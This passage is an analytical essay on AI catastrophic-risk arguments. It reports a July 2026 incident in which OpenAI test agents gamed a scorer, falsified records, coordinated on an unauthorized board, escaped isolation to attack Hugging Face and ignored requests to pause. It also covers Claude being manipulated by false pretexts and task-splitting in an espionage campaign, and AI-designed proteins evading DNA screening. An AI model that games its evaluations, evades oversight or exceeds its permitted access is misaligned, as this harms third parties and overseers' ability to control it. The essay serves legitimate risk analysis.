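But the intentional stance also weakens Seymour's argument. People who guard a computer network need to predict what an attacker will do, and Seymour concedes in Jacobin that the stance predicts well in a range of tested circumstances. The paper by Grzankowski and colleagues presents Dennett as holding that predictive power justifies talk of mental states. Seymour wants the predictions but insists on a further difference between ascribed and real goals, which someone who follows Dennett has no reason to accept.

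His phrase "tested circumstances" raises a fair question about whether the stance works outside them. A stance that predicts an agent's behavior during a coding task might fail badly if applied to a superintelligence ten years from now. Because forecasts of takeover extrapolate so far, they need more support than the usefulness of saying "it wants to pass the test."

Salvaggio's concern is different: blame. He often asks what a model is trying to do, but he objects when companies treat this as the only question, because doing so shifts responsibility from the system's designers to the system. He would also ask where the "trying" came from. He is equally critical of people who use the design stance to treat a model as fully predictable or to dismiss its text as meaningless. Text that opens applications or runs code affects the world, whether or not there is intent behind it.

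### The Hugging Face incident

These arguments can be applied to a real case, the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well several models could break into software. Each agent had to exploit a particular weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, without access to the internet.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened instead. METR is a research group that evaluates AI systems, and its investigators spent six days at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board that OpenAI had not authorized. About 700 of them took part in the attack, including more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board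 for at least four hours when it began.

The agents appear to have been pursuing a passing score. Many had impossible tasks, because the weakness they were supposed to exploit did not allow a break-in. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Most of the agents had found a way to work out the flag without doing the task. But they had also read that the automatic scorer would check how they got it, so they looked for ways to deceive the scorer.

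Both accounts describe an attempt to cheat on a test, but they differ somewhat on why it led to Hugging Face. OpenAI says a primary driver was the search for solutions online. METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, since many were already confident that their tasks had no solution. METR's investigators had far more material than they could read, and they relied heavily on AI agents, which they say were often unreliable.

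The agents were also wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version didn't check how they had obtained the flag, so the attack gained them nothing. This mistake is a problem for the no-goals argument, because calling a model a fixed function doesn't explain why agents with a correct answer kept attacking another company for days. An explanation has to include the passing score they were trying to get and their false assumption that the scorer would check how they got the flag. METR writes that the agents "believed" this, which need only mean that the assumption appeared in their written reasoning and shaped what they did next.

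The agents also adjusted to obstacles. In early July, OpenAI's security team rebuilt the affected service, which happened to erase an earlier board, and agents had set up another by July 8. This was goal-directed behavior by the definition above, whether or not the agents had conscious experiences.

Popular retellings went further. The introduction to Hedges's *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State (w/ Jill Lepore)* says the swarm "developed its own goals rather than those assigned to it". Fortune (2026) had reported nearly the opposite, that the models were not pursuing a goal of their own choosing. Fortune was closer to the truth about how the activity started, since OpenAI had set the test and the agents were trying to pass it. But some agents later stopped working on their own tasks and began to gather access and information for the group, which nobody had assigned them to do, though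 these new aims grew out of an assigned one. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, then carried on after another agent posted "GO".

### Imitation and weak security

Skeptics describe the same events differently. TechCentral.ie attributes them to a simulation of thought that copied hacker games and met very poor computer security. Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026), an Italian summary of Seymour's essay, says Seymour sees no rebellion in them. In his account, OpenAI had connected the models to tools and loosened their restrictions, and the models did what they had been prepared to do. Mounk, in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, mentions the related idea that models pick up plots about taking over the world from science fiction in their training data.

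OpenAI's findings support part of this. The company had left out safeguards it uses in its public products. In later tests, adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could make the models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. OpenAI also says its existing monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, had it been running. People made these decisions, so describing the incident only as "the AI escaped" understates their responsibility.

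Imitation may also explain the style of the messages, with their secret code names and cries of excitement. It explains less about how the attack succeeded. The agents found and combined weaknesses that nobody had previously reported, which takes more than repeating lines from a film. Agents that can do this are dangerous even if, as a skeptic could say, they are imitating the methods of real security researchers.

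The intruders ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. The company would have had the same damage to repair if they had felt hatred. That damage was far below the scale of a catastrophe.

The distinction matters more for prevention. If the behavior came from stories in the training data, developers might reduce it by changing the data. OpenAI points to another source, a training run that contributed to the main model involved. Complex forms of cheating became more common during that run and training then reinforced them, a problem that removing science fiction would not fix.

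Weak security is an even less comforting explanation. TechCentral's columnist says appalling security is routine throughout industry, on "basically, every server in the world". If so, the next group of agents will find many other servers to break into.

Seymour claims that the programs did what OpenAI had prepared them to do. If this means that they did what OpenAI intended, it is only partly true, because OpenAI had prepared them to attack software in isolation and they broke out of it. If it means only that their behavior resulted from their training and the conditions of the test, it is true, but it would be equally true of an AI that seized a power grid, so using it to dismiss the danger commits the redescription fallacy.

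### What a takeover would still require

One can reject the no-goals argument and still doubt that AI will take over. Jerry Kaplan, an AI expert who teaches at Stanford, has argued that something like AGI may already exist, yet he tells Mounk that extinction by AI is in the same category as aliens landing tomorrow. The July incident gives his position some support, because it fell well short of what a takeover would require.

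A takeover would need lasting aims. The worst of the attack on Hugging Face was over within a few days. On July 12 a large share of the agents stopped at once, including every central coordinator METR had identified, and activity dropped sharply. METR could not determine why. Other agents went on to attack OpenAI's own systems until July 19. But all of this activity depended on test runs that OpenAI was paying for, and the agents' original aim was a score. Some agents ruined their own chances of passing to get information for the others, which served the group's purpose but was hardly self-preservation.

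A takeover would also need the systems to deceive people who were looking for deception. The agents worked hard to falsify records of their actions, and METR found successful falsification in about 7% of the records it examined, all of it on a small scale. Where the agents wrote down a reason, it was always to fool the automatic scorer, never humans. METR's remit did not cover whether the agents would have done something much worse in other circumstances.

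Coordination would be even harder. In July the agents got in one another's way and ignored requests to pause. A few refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. None of this prevented the break-in, but a secret plot against humans could fail if a single participant warned someone. If each of 700 agents had an independent 1% chance of doing so, the chance that all would keep quiet would be $0.99^{700}$, or about 0.09%. The chance would be higher if the agents were copies of the same model, since whatever kept one quiet would probably keep the others quiet too. In July, a security alert led OpenAI to the agents 11 days after they had rebuilt their board.

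## Catastrophic misuse without general or superhuman AI

An AI plotting on its own would need lasting aims, secrecy and coordination. An AI that assists a human attacker can be far more limited, because the attacker supplies the aim, keeps the secret and does whatever the AI can't. It only has to help with the steps that were holding the attacker back. If such a system could help someone cause a catastrophe, premise 3 is false.

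### Measuring what AI adds

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the other means they have. The comparison matters because skeptics often object that a chatbot's dangerous answers were already in libraries and on the internet. If a chatbot recites a textbook to someone who owns the textbook, the uplift is zero, however alarming the transcript looks. Researchers therefore compare people who have AI and the internet with people who have the internet alone. They often express the result as a ratio:

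$$U=\frac{P(\text{success}\mid \text{AI and internet})}{P(\text{success}\mid \text{internet alone})}$$

A ratio of 1 means that AI made no difference, and a ratio of 2 means that it doubled the chance of success.

The size of the danger depends on the uplift ratio $U$, the number of people $N$ who try to cause a disaster, and the probability $p$ that each would succeed without AI. The expected number of successes with AI is $N\times p\times U$. If 1,000 people try, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding without AI, an uplift of 1.4 raises the expected number of disasters from 0.1 to 0.14. If only ten people try, it rises from 0.001 to 0.0014. Nobody knows $N$ or $p$ with any precision, and AI might also raise $N$ by making the attempt look feasible, which an experiment on volunteers can't detect.

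News reports of misuse often describe use, which is easier to observe than uplift. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes University of Cambridge research on Boko Haram militants, who used ChatGPT, Claude and other chatbots to produce propaganda and design explosive devices. The group evidently found the tools worth using. But Boko Haram was building bombs long before chatbots existed, so measuring the uplift would require knowing how much worse its devices would have been without the chatbots' help.

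### A list of toxic molecules

The best-known warning from chemistry dates from 2022, when Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug-discovery company, described an experiment with software that proposed new molecules and predicted their effects on the body. The software normally avoided toxic compounds, but the researchers had it look for them instead, and it produced 40,000 candidates in less than six hours. These included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons, and new molecules that the software predicted would be even more toxic. Journalists still cite the figure, most recently in MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), a Japanese article whose title means "The day AI gives birth to biological weapons".

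The software couldn't hold a conversation or do anything else that people associate with general AI, so dangerous output doesn't require general AI. But the company made none of the molecules, and its list of candidates contained only predictions. Someone using the list would still have to find out which predictions were correct, work out how to make a compound, get ingredients that governments control, and survive long enough to deliver the result.

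People who work on biological risks often cite Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve gas sarin on three Tokyo commuter lines in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. According to The Irish Times, they fear that AI could make such attacks easier for similar groups. The cult had money, trained chemists and its own plant, and sarin had been known since the 1930s. Aum's difficulties were in production and delivery, so a list of 40,000 more poisons would have done little to help it. A modest AI system that was good at solving production problems would therefore be more worrying than one that invents molecules.

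### Dangerous proteins in disguise

Biologists now have similar software for proteins and whole genomes. To make a design, most people order the DNA from a manufacturer. These companies use software to compare orders with known sequences of concern. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI could get past this software in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*.

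A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a different chain can sometimes do the same job, so screening software that looks for known sequences may miss a rewritten version of a dangerous protein. Researchers used freely available design software to rewrite known dangerous proteins. According to heise's *Study*, a German news report, they produced more than 75,000 variants and ran them through four commercial screening systems. Thousands got through. The researchers then worked with the industry on a fix, and the updated systems caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial, according to GlobalSpec.

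The remaining 3% is still a lot when software can generate thousands of variants. But the sequences were computer predictions, and nobody knows how many would work as proteins. Wittmann and colleagues speak only of variants "more likely to retain" the original function. The researchers found a weakness in one safeguard and, with the companies, mostly fixed it. An outside scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre saw a harder problem, since the software screens for known proteins of concern and future ones may not resemble them. The US government has since imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which drew "tempered praise" from biosecurity experts, according to a headline in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*.

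*Silicon meets DNA*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that Stanford University and the Arc Institute announced in August 2026 that AI had helped them write complete, working genomes. Sixteen of the designs became viruses that infected and killed the bacterium *E. coli*. Viruses of this type attack bacteria, not people, but they are counterexamples to the objection that AI designs exist only on a computer.

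### Why design tools and chatbots are different problems

A chatbot could increase the number of people able to do what experts can already do. A specialized design tool mostly helps people who have a laboratory and know what to do with a sequence, and the worry is that an expert might use it to make something worse than nature has produced, or something that existing defenses don't recognize. The objection that the information was already available is much stronger against a chatbot that conveniently explains a published method than against a design tool, which can produce a sequence that nobody has published.

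The safeguards differ too. A company that runs a chatbot can read suspicious conversations, refuse requests and close accounts, but anyone can run an open-source design tool on their own computer, and the input may be a string of letters that reveals nothing about why the person wants the result. This is why Wittmann and colleagues call DNA synthesis a "choke point" that a design has to pass through to become physical. Some design tools are also small. *Silicon meets DNA* points out that a relatively lightweight model trained on good biological data can design toxins or new viruses of this kind, which is a problem for laws that target large models.

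Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, thinks chatbots have had a relatively limited effect on biological risk so far, according to Enikos's Greek summary of a *New York Times* analysis. He thinks this could change as models built for biological research improve.

The two problems could also merge. An agent can operate other software, so a chatbot might one day run a design tool for a user who doesn't understand it. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* attributes the danger to this kind of "reduced friction" for people who already intend harm.

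### Novices in a laboratory

Laboratory work depends on practical skill as well as information, and skeptics often say that a would-be attacker will lack the skill. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this claim in the largest public randomized trial of its kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants came to a fully equipped laboratory for four hours a day. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading chatbots along with the internet and 76 to use the internet alone.

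All participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together modeled building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that doesn't cause disease. The people who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The main measure, registered before the trial began, was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

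| Outcome | Chatbots and internet | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among participants who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Chatbots made no detectable difference on the main measure. The uplift ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the true effect could have been a large reduction or a large increase. The difference in growing cells was not quite statistically significant for the whole group (P = 0.059) but was significant among the regular attenders (P = 0.025).

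Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues added an unplanned analysis that pooled evidence from all the tasks. They estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the true ratio was above 1. At 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, the completion rate was higher among participants with chatbots than among those without. Participants with chatbots also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

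These results give reason to doubt that danger can be inferred directly from written tests. Leading models had been outscoring experts on tests of biological knowledge, and the specialists and skilled forecasters the team surveyed expected chatbots to raise completion of the core tasks from 12% to 27%. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any chatbot. The study's conditions also favored the chatbots. The models ran without the filters that companies use to block dangerous requests, participants had a laboratory and materials that a real attacker would first have to obtain, and they could practice the steps separately instead of joining them into one project.

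However, the trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. If chatbots had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial with so few successes would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board, so readers might suspect a bias toward a reassuring result. But the funders had no authority over the design, and the researchers registered the main measure beforehand, which left less room to adjust it.

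How far the result applies today depends on why the novices failed. If they lacked practical laboratory skills, better chatbots would help little. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the participants' transcripts and found that the chatbots had often given wrong advice. So the novices failed partly because of the models, which can improve. In a graphic accompanying the analysis, a mid-2025 model recommends the wrong DNA fragments and assembly method, and a 2026 model recommends the correct ones. But advice that looked right on paper misled the forecasters the first time, so only another laboratory trial could show whether novices succeed with the newer models.

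In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further and argue that inexperience was never much of a defense, because the simplest forms of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills. Hong's figures give some support to this view, since more than half of the people without chatbots taught themselves to grow cells, a task the researchers had expected to depend on a mentor. Yet about 93% of the same group failed to complete the core tasks, so inexperience still stops most people from doing something harder.

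The trial also provides little evidence about experts. As Hong and colleagues point out, a trained biologist can recognize a bad answer and ask a better question. Such a person may also already have access to a laboratory. In the formula above, $p$ is therefore larger for experts, while $N$ is smaller because there are far fewer of them than novices. Nobody has published a comparable trial of experts from which to estimate $U$.

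### An espionage campaign run through Claude

Cyberattacks don't require laboratory skill, because the attacker's materials are software. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described a group that had used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic called the group GTG-1002 and said the Chinese state sponsored it. The company confirmed a "handful" of successful break-ins.

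The hackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defenses. They also divided the attack into tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude then mapped networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and sorted stolen data by its value. Anthropic estimated that it did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The humans chose the targets and approved a few steps, such as the first break-in and the taking of data. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and its human operator for two to ten minutes.

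Many security specialists disbelieved Anthropic's account of an AI cyberattack, or at least thought it unproven. Daniel Card called the report a "marketing stunt", according to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published none of the digital traces that would let other defenders look for the same intruders. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Dan Tentler refuses to believe that attackers can get models to "jump through hoops that nobody else can". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a worried US senator that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were manipulating him, as The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* recounts. China's foreign ministry said that China does not support hacking. Anthropic's Klein told CyberScoop about similarities with earlier Chinese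 operations and the hackers' office hours, but said he couldn't reveal all the evidence.

The complaint about missing traces is fair, because without them outsiders had only Anthropic's word for most of the story. The suspicion of marketing is a reason to give that word less weight. But a company writing purely to advertise would probably have left out that Claude often exaggerated its findings, claimed to have passwords that didn't work, and presented public information as discoveries. Anthropic calls these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

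A better objection is that the figure of 80% to 90% measures the AI's share of the work, not how much it added to what the attackers could already do. A well-funded state group might have broken into the same places with more staff. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* summarizes the view of specialists at the time that AI agents were not much more effective than hacking tools that had been around for decades. Uren (2025), writing for Lawfare, nevertheless saw a real gain in speed and scale for attackers who care more about "hacking everything" than about staying hidden. An attacker can do more damage by attacking more targets at once, even if a competent human could carry out any one of the break-ins. The case doesn't show what a lone amateur could do with the same tools.

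### Simulated networks

Since then, outsiders have tested the models directly. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks on which a model has to carry out an attack from beginning to end. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network and takes 32 steps to complete, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that this Anthropic model was the first to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. It did not complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version of the model had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

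AISI cautioned that both networks were small, that nobody was defending them, and that the model started with access to them and was not penalized for setting off alarms. A skeptic could fairly object that this is much easier than attacking a defended network from outside.

AISI's next range, Zero Energy, was much harder. It simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, with stronger security and no planted weaknesses. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that those two OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI had spent five months building and securing the range, and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI described its results as a lower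 bound on what the models can do.

The objection about defenders has become narrower, but it still stands. Zero Energy, the simulated network, had no human security team. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, says the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization, or that a model could evade a capable security team. He also thinks the network may be more secure than many real ones. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into a real company, Hugging Face, without anyone telling them to.

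AISI switched off the models' safeguards for this test, so an ordinary customer couldn't repeat it. But anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that open-weight models were about seven months behind the leading closed ones in AISI's tests on cyber ranges. If that gap holds, safeguards on the best models delay this kind of misuse more than they prevent it.

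### From serious harm to catastrophe

None of these cases came close to a catastrophe. GTG-1002 stole data, and Aum killed 13 people without any help from AI. To cause mass deaths, an attacker needs a way to multiply such damage, and the available ways differ between fields.

A chemical weapon harms people only where someone releases it, so killing very large numbers takes a great deal of material and many successful releases, whereas a germ can make more of itself. If each infected person infects $R$ others on average, one case leads to about $R^n$ new cases in the $n$th round of infection. With $R=2$, that is about a million new cases in the 20th round. With $R=0.5$, an attack that infects 100 people leads to only about 200 cases in total, including the first 100. One successful release of a sufficiently contagious germ could therefore kill very large numbers, unless vaccines, isolation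 or other measures bring $R$ below 1. This is why discussions of catastrophic misuse focus mostly on biology, even though the evidence of uplift is much stronger in computer security. The proteins in the Wittmann study couldn't spread from person to person, and making a harmless virus in a well-stocked laboratory is a long way from starting a pandemic.

Malicious software can copy itself too, but people can usually restore the computers it infects. In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread around the world and cost companies billions of dollars, but most of them were working again within weeks. For a cyberattack to become a catastrophe, it would have to destroy equipment that takes months to replace, or keep water, power or hospitals out of action for longer than people can manage without them. Completing Cooling Tower shows that a model can attack simulated industrial systems when nobody resists,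 but not that a country would be unable to restore its power after an attack.

Premise 3 is still false as a general claim. The 1918 influenza pandemic happened without AI, so there is no reason a person trying to start a pandemic would need a superhuman system. The remaining disagreement is about how much a limited system would help. The best estimate is that mid-2025 models help novices in a laboratory by a modest and uncertain amount. There is no comparable measurement for experts using current models, and this lack of data doesn't justify assuming either that the models add nothing or that they add a lot.

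Many people who reject the extinction story accept some of this, including the Noema essayists and the TechCentral columnist. Others accept that misuse is possible but think existing defenses are good enough, a view that MIT Technology Review attributes to quite a few scientists. Their confidence depends on how well those defenses work, not on whether general AI ever arrives.

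## What present limits and trends say about future systems

Because Coxon and Hubinger warned about future systems, a skeptic who wants to answer them has to say something about what AI will become. Skeptics make three claims here, often without separating them:

- AI systems are weak now.
- They will stay weak.
- Their path is too uncertain to act on.

People who worry about catastrophe can grant that AI is weak now but argue that the risk depends on how capable it becomes. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox advises policymakers to pay more attention to how fast AI is improving than to how capable it is now. That advice is sensible if researchers can measure the rate of improvement and there is some reason to think it will continue.

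### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure of the slope is METR's time horizon, which a team including Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) introduced in March 2025. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has an AI agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

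$$P(\text{success}\mid t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/H_{50})^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a task takes a human expert, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. $H_{50}$ is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent's predicted success rate is 50%.

The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, though people often take it for the length of time an agent can work by itself. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. The even chance of success is also an average, and an agent's chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An attacker who kept retrying would gain only on the tasks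 with mixed results.

In January, METR (2026) recalculated its time horizons with a larger set of tasks. The new estimates were 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). In May, METR added an estimate of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

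METR's original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that growth might have sped up in 2024. The January recalculation gave a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024. Some of the faster growth came from the new tasks, since the old ones gave 109 days for the same period. Switching to the new tasks also raised GPT-5's horizon from 137 minutes by more than an hour, though the model had not changed. In March METR corrected an error, lowering recent scores by up to 20%.

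METR published its latest update on November 20, 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities also "are getting harder to measure". In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which relies partly on a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months. No model met METR's standard on work that calls for judgment.

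### Two other measures

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch reports best scores of 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice as fast as before.

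By Epoch's rule of thumb, five points on the index correspond to one doubling of METR's horizon. Fifteen points a year would then be three doublings, or one every four months, which is close to METR's figures. Both measures rely heavily on tasks that a computer can score, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Epoch AI has also looked for the speed-up in four separate metrics. On three, models that reason step by step improved two to three times as fast as models that don't, and Epoch found no sign of acceleration on the fourth.

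The ARC-AGI-3 test puts a model into small puzzle worlds it has not seen before, without telling it the rules, and scores how efficiently it works out what to do. People can solve all of these puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best score of 0.50% for the leading models when the test launched in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

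OpenAI advertises a score of 99.9%, which Astra got with software that OpenAI designed to manage the model's memory. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* explains that the 62.7% score comes from the test's neutral software, so only that figure belongs in a trend. The foundation also says a perfect score would not prove general intelligence, because the puzzles are closed worlds with fixed rules. But an autocomplete that could only repeat familiar text should have kept scoring near zero on puzzles it had never seen, and the best score rose above that level within a few months.

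### Four months or seven

If the horizon is $H_0$ now and doubles every $d$ months, then after $t$ months it will be

$$H(t)=H_0\times 2^{t/d}$$

A small difference in $d$ soon becomes a large difference in $H$. A horizon of one hour would grow like this:

| Months from now | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 16 | 16 hours | 4.9 hours |
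| 24 | 64 hours | 11 hours |
| 32 | 256 hours | 24 hours |

Two forecasters extrapolate from METR's data. One expects the faster progress since 2024 to continue and predicts that, after 32 months, an AI will be able to do a month and a half of full-time work. The other thinks the faster pace is temporary and predicts an AI that can do three days of full-time work by then.

One argument for a burst, made on the LessWrong page for *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, is that developers had been using far less computing power for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, and horizons jumped as they closed the gap. On this view, the old pace then returns because the gap can be closed only once, and the burst moves the long-run trend forward by less than a year. *METR Time Horizons*, written after the January update, also expects growth to slow, in 2026 or 2027. It puts growth at about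 ten times a year, up from about three times before 2024. Ten times a year is one doubling every 3.6 months, the rate Faisal reports for November 2026, so the slowdown had apparently not arrived by then.

### Whether the curve will flatten

Nothing grows exponentially forever, and a skeptic can fairly ask why AI should be different. Many technologies follow an S-shaped curve, climbing steeply and then leveling off near a ceiling. METR doesn't fit such a curve to its data because it has seen no sign of slowing, and because small changes in the early data would greatly change the estimated ceiling.

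The data cannot rule out a ceiling not far above present systems, but they also give no reason to expect one there. On the standard S-curve, growth slows in proportion to how much of the distance to the ceiling has been covered, so a system at a tenth of its ceiling grows only 10% more slowly than a pure exponential. For example, if a 16-hour horizon would double every four months without a ceiling, a ceiling of 160 hours would lengthen the doubling time to 4.4 months. METR's estimate of the doubling time moved by more than that when it changed its tasks.

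The METR researcher's post *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* advises against extending the trend lines much past one month of work. Beyond that point, AI might be speeding up its own development, or limits on computing power might slow that development around 2030. It is also unclear what counts as a month-long task, though the post suggests something like a new employee's first project.

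METR's tests have a ceiling too. To raise it, researchers need tasks that take a person weeks, and they have to pay people to do them. Models reach the top of other benchmarks sooner. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. When the set launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, although Epoch has since corrected many of the problems. Once a model gets nearly everything right, the test can't measure how much better the next model is.

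### Half the time is not reliability

A tool that fails half the time is useless for many purposes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's time horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. Fitting METR's curve to both figures gives a $\beta$ of about 0.58 and a 99% horizon of about seven seconds.

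The seven-second figure is too unreliable to take literally. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result completely. But the calculation shows that a model with a horizon of nearly five hours can still fail often on much shorter tasks.

METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow about as fast as the 50% horizon, because the 80% horizon has done so. If that is right, unreliability delays capable systems but does not prevent them. Going from 27 minutes to 4 hours 49 minutes takes 3.4 doublings, or about 14 months if each doubling takes four months and two years if each takes seven. Early evidence fits this projection, since METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview was about three hours by the spring of 2026.

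### Benchmarks and jobs

METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a day of anyone's job. Its tasks come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, while most jobs involve goals that no program can score and work with other people. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic check. The eight hours is also the time a task would take someone new to the project, and an experienced employee might need far less.

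METR's studies of working programmers show how large the gap can be. In early 2025, when the best models had horizons of about 50 minutes, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on their tasks with AI than without it. METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools. Developers from the original study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, but both uncertainty ranges included no effect. METR thinks the real gain is probably larger, because the developers and tasks that benefit most tend to drop out of the experiment.

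Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, points to the consequences of errors as another difference between benchmarks and real life. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* he observes that agents that write research reports are more useful than agents that shop, because a flawed report does less harm than a wrong purchase. This is a good reason to expect slow adoption by ordinary businesses, but it is less reassuring about attackers who lose almost nothing when an attempt fails.

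### Research tasks inside OpenAI

The most direct challenge to the trend comes from a company's own data. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported on the tasks its researchers give to coding agents. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam pointed out how short the successful tasks were. Without human help, the agents succeeded on only 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. He estimated their 80% horizon at roughly 15 minutes, with July's results close to the average since January. Converting Epoch's index into METR's measure would have given GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's model of that summer, a horizon of about four hours, 16 times as long.

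Naam admits that his comparison isn't like for like. A 15-minute task for an OpenAI researcher who knows the code might take METR's newcomer several hours. Another weakness is that he counts only successes without intervention, though a researcher may step in because the plan has changed, not because the agent was failing. OpenAI reports that success rates generally rose from January to July in several ranges of task length, but that over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one intervention. This supports Naam's main point, because a model that needs a person to put it back on track can't yet do research alone.

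By November, Naam had newer data and no longer described OpenAI's internal horizon as flat. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he reports that it grew from June to October, but far more slowly than METR's chart or the boldest forecasts imply, and he thinks the gap is widening. This is the best evidence that benchmark trends exaggerate the pace of useful progress, but it covers only a few months at one company.

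### Anthropic's faster year

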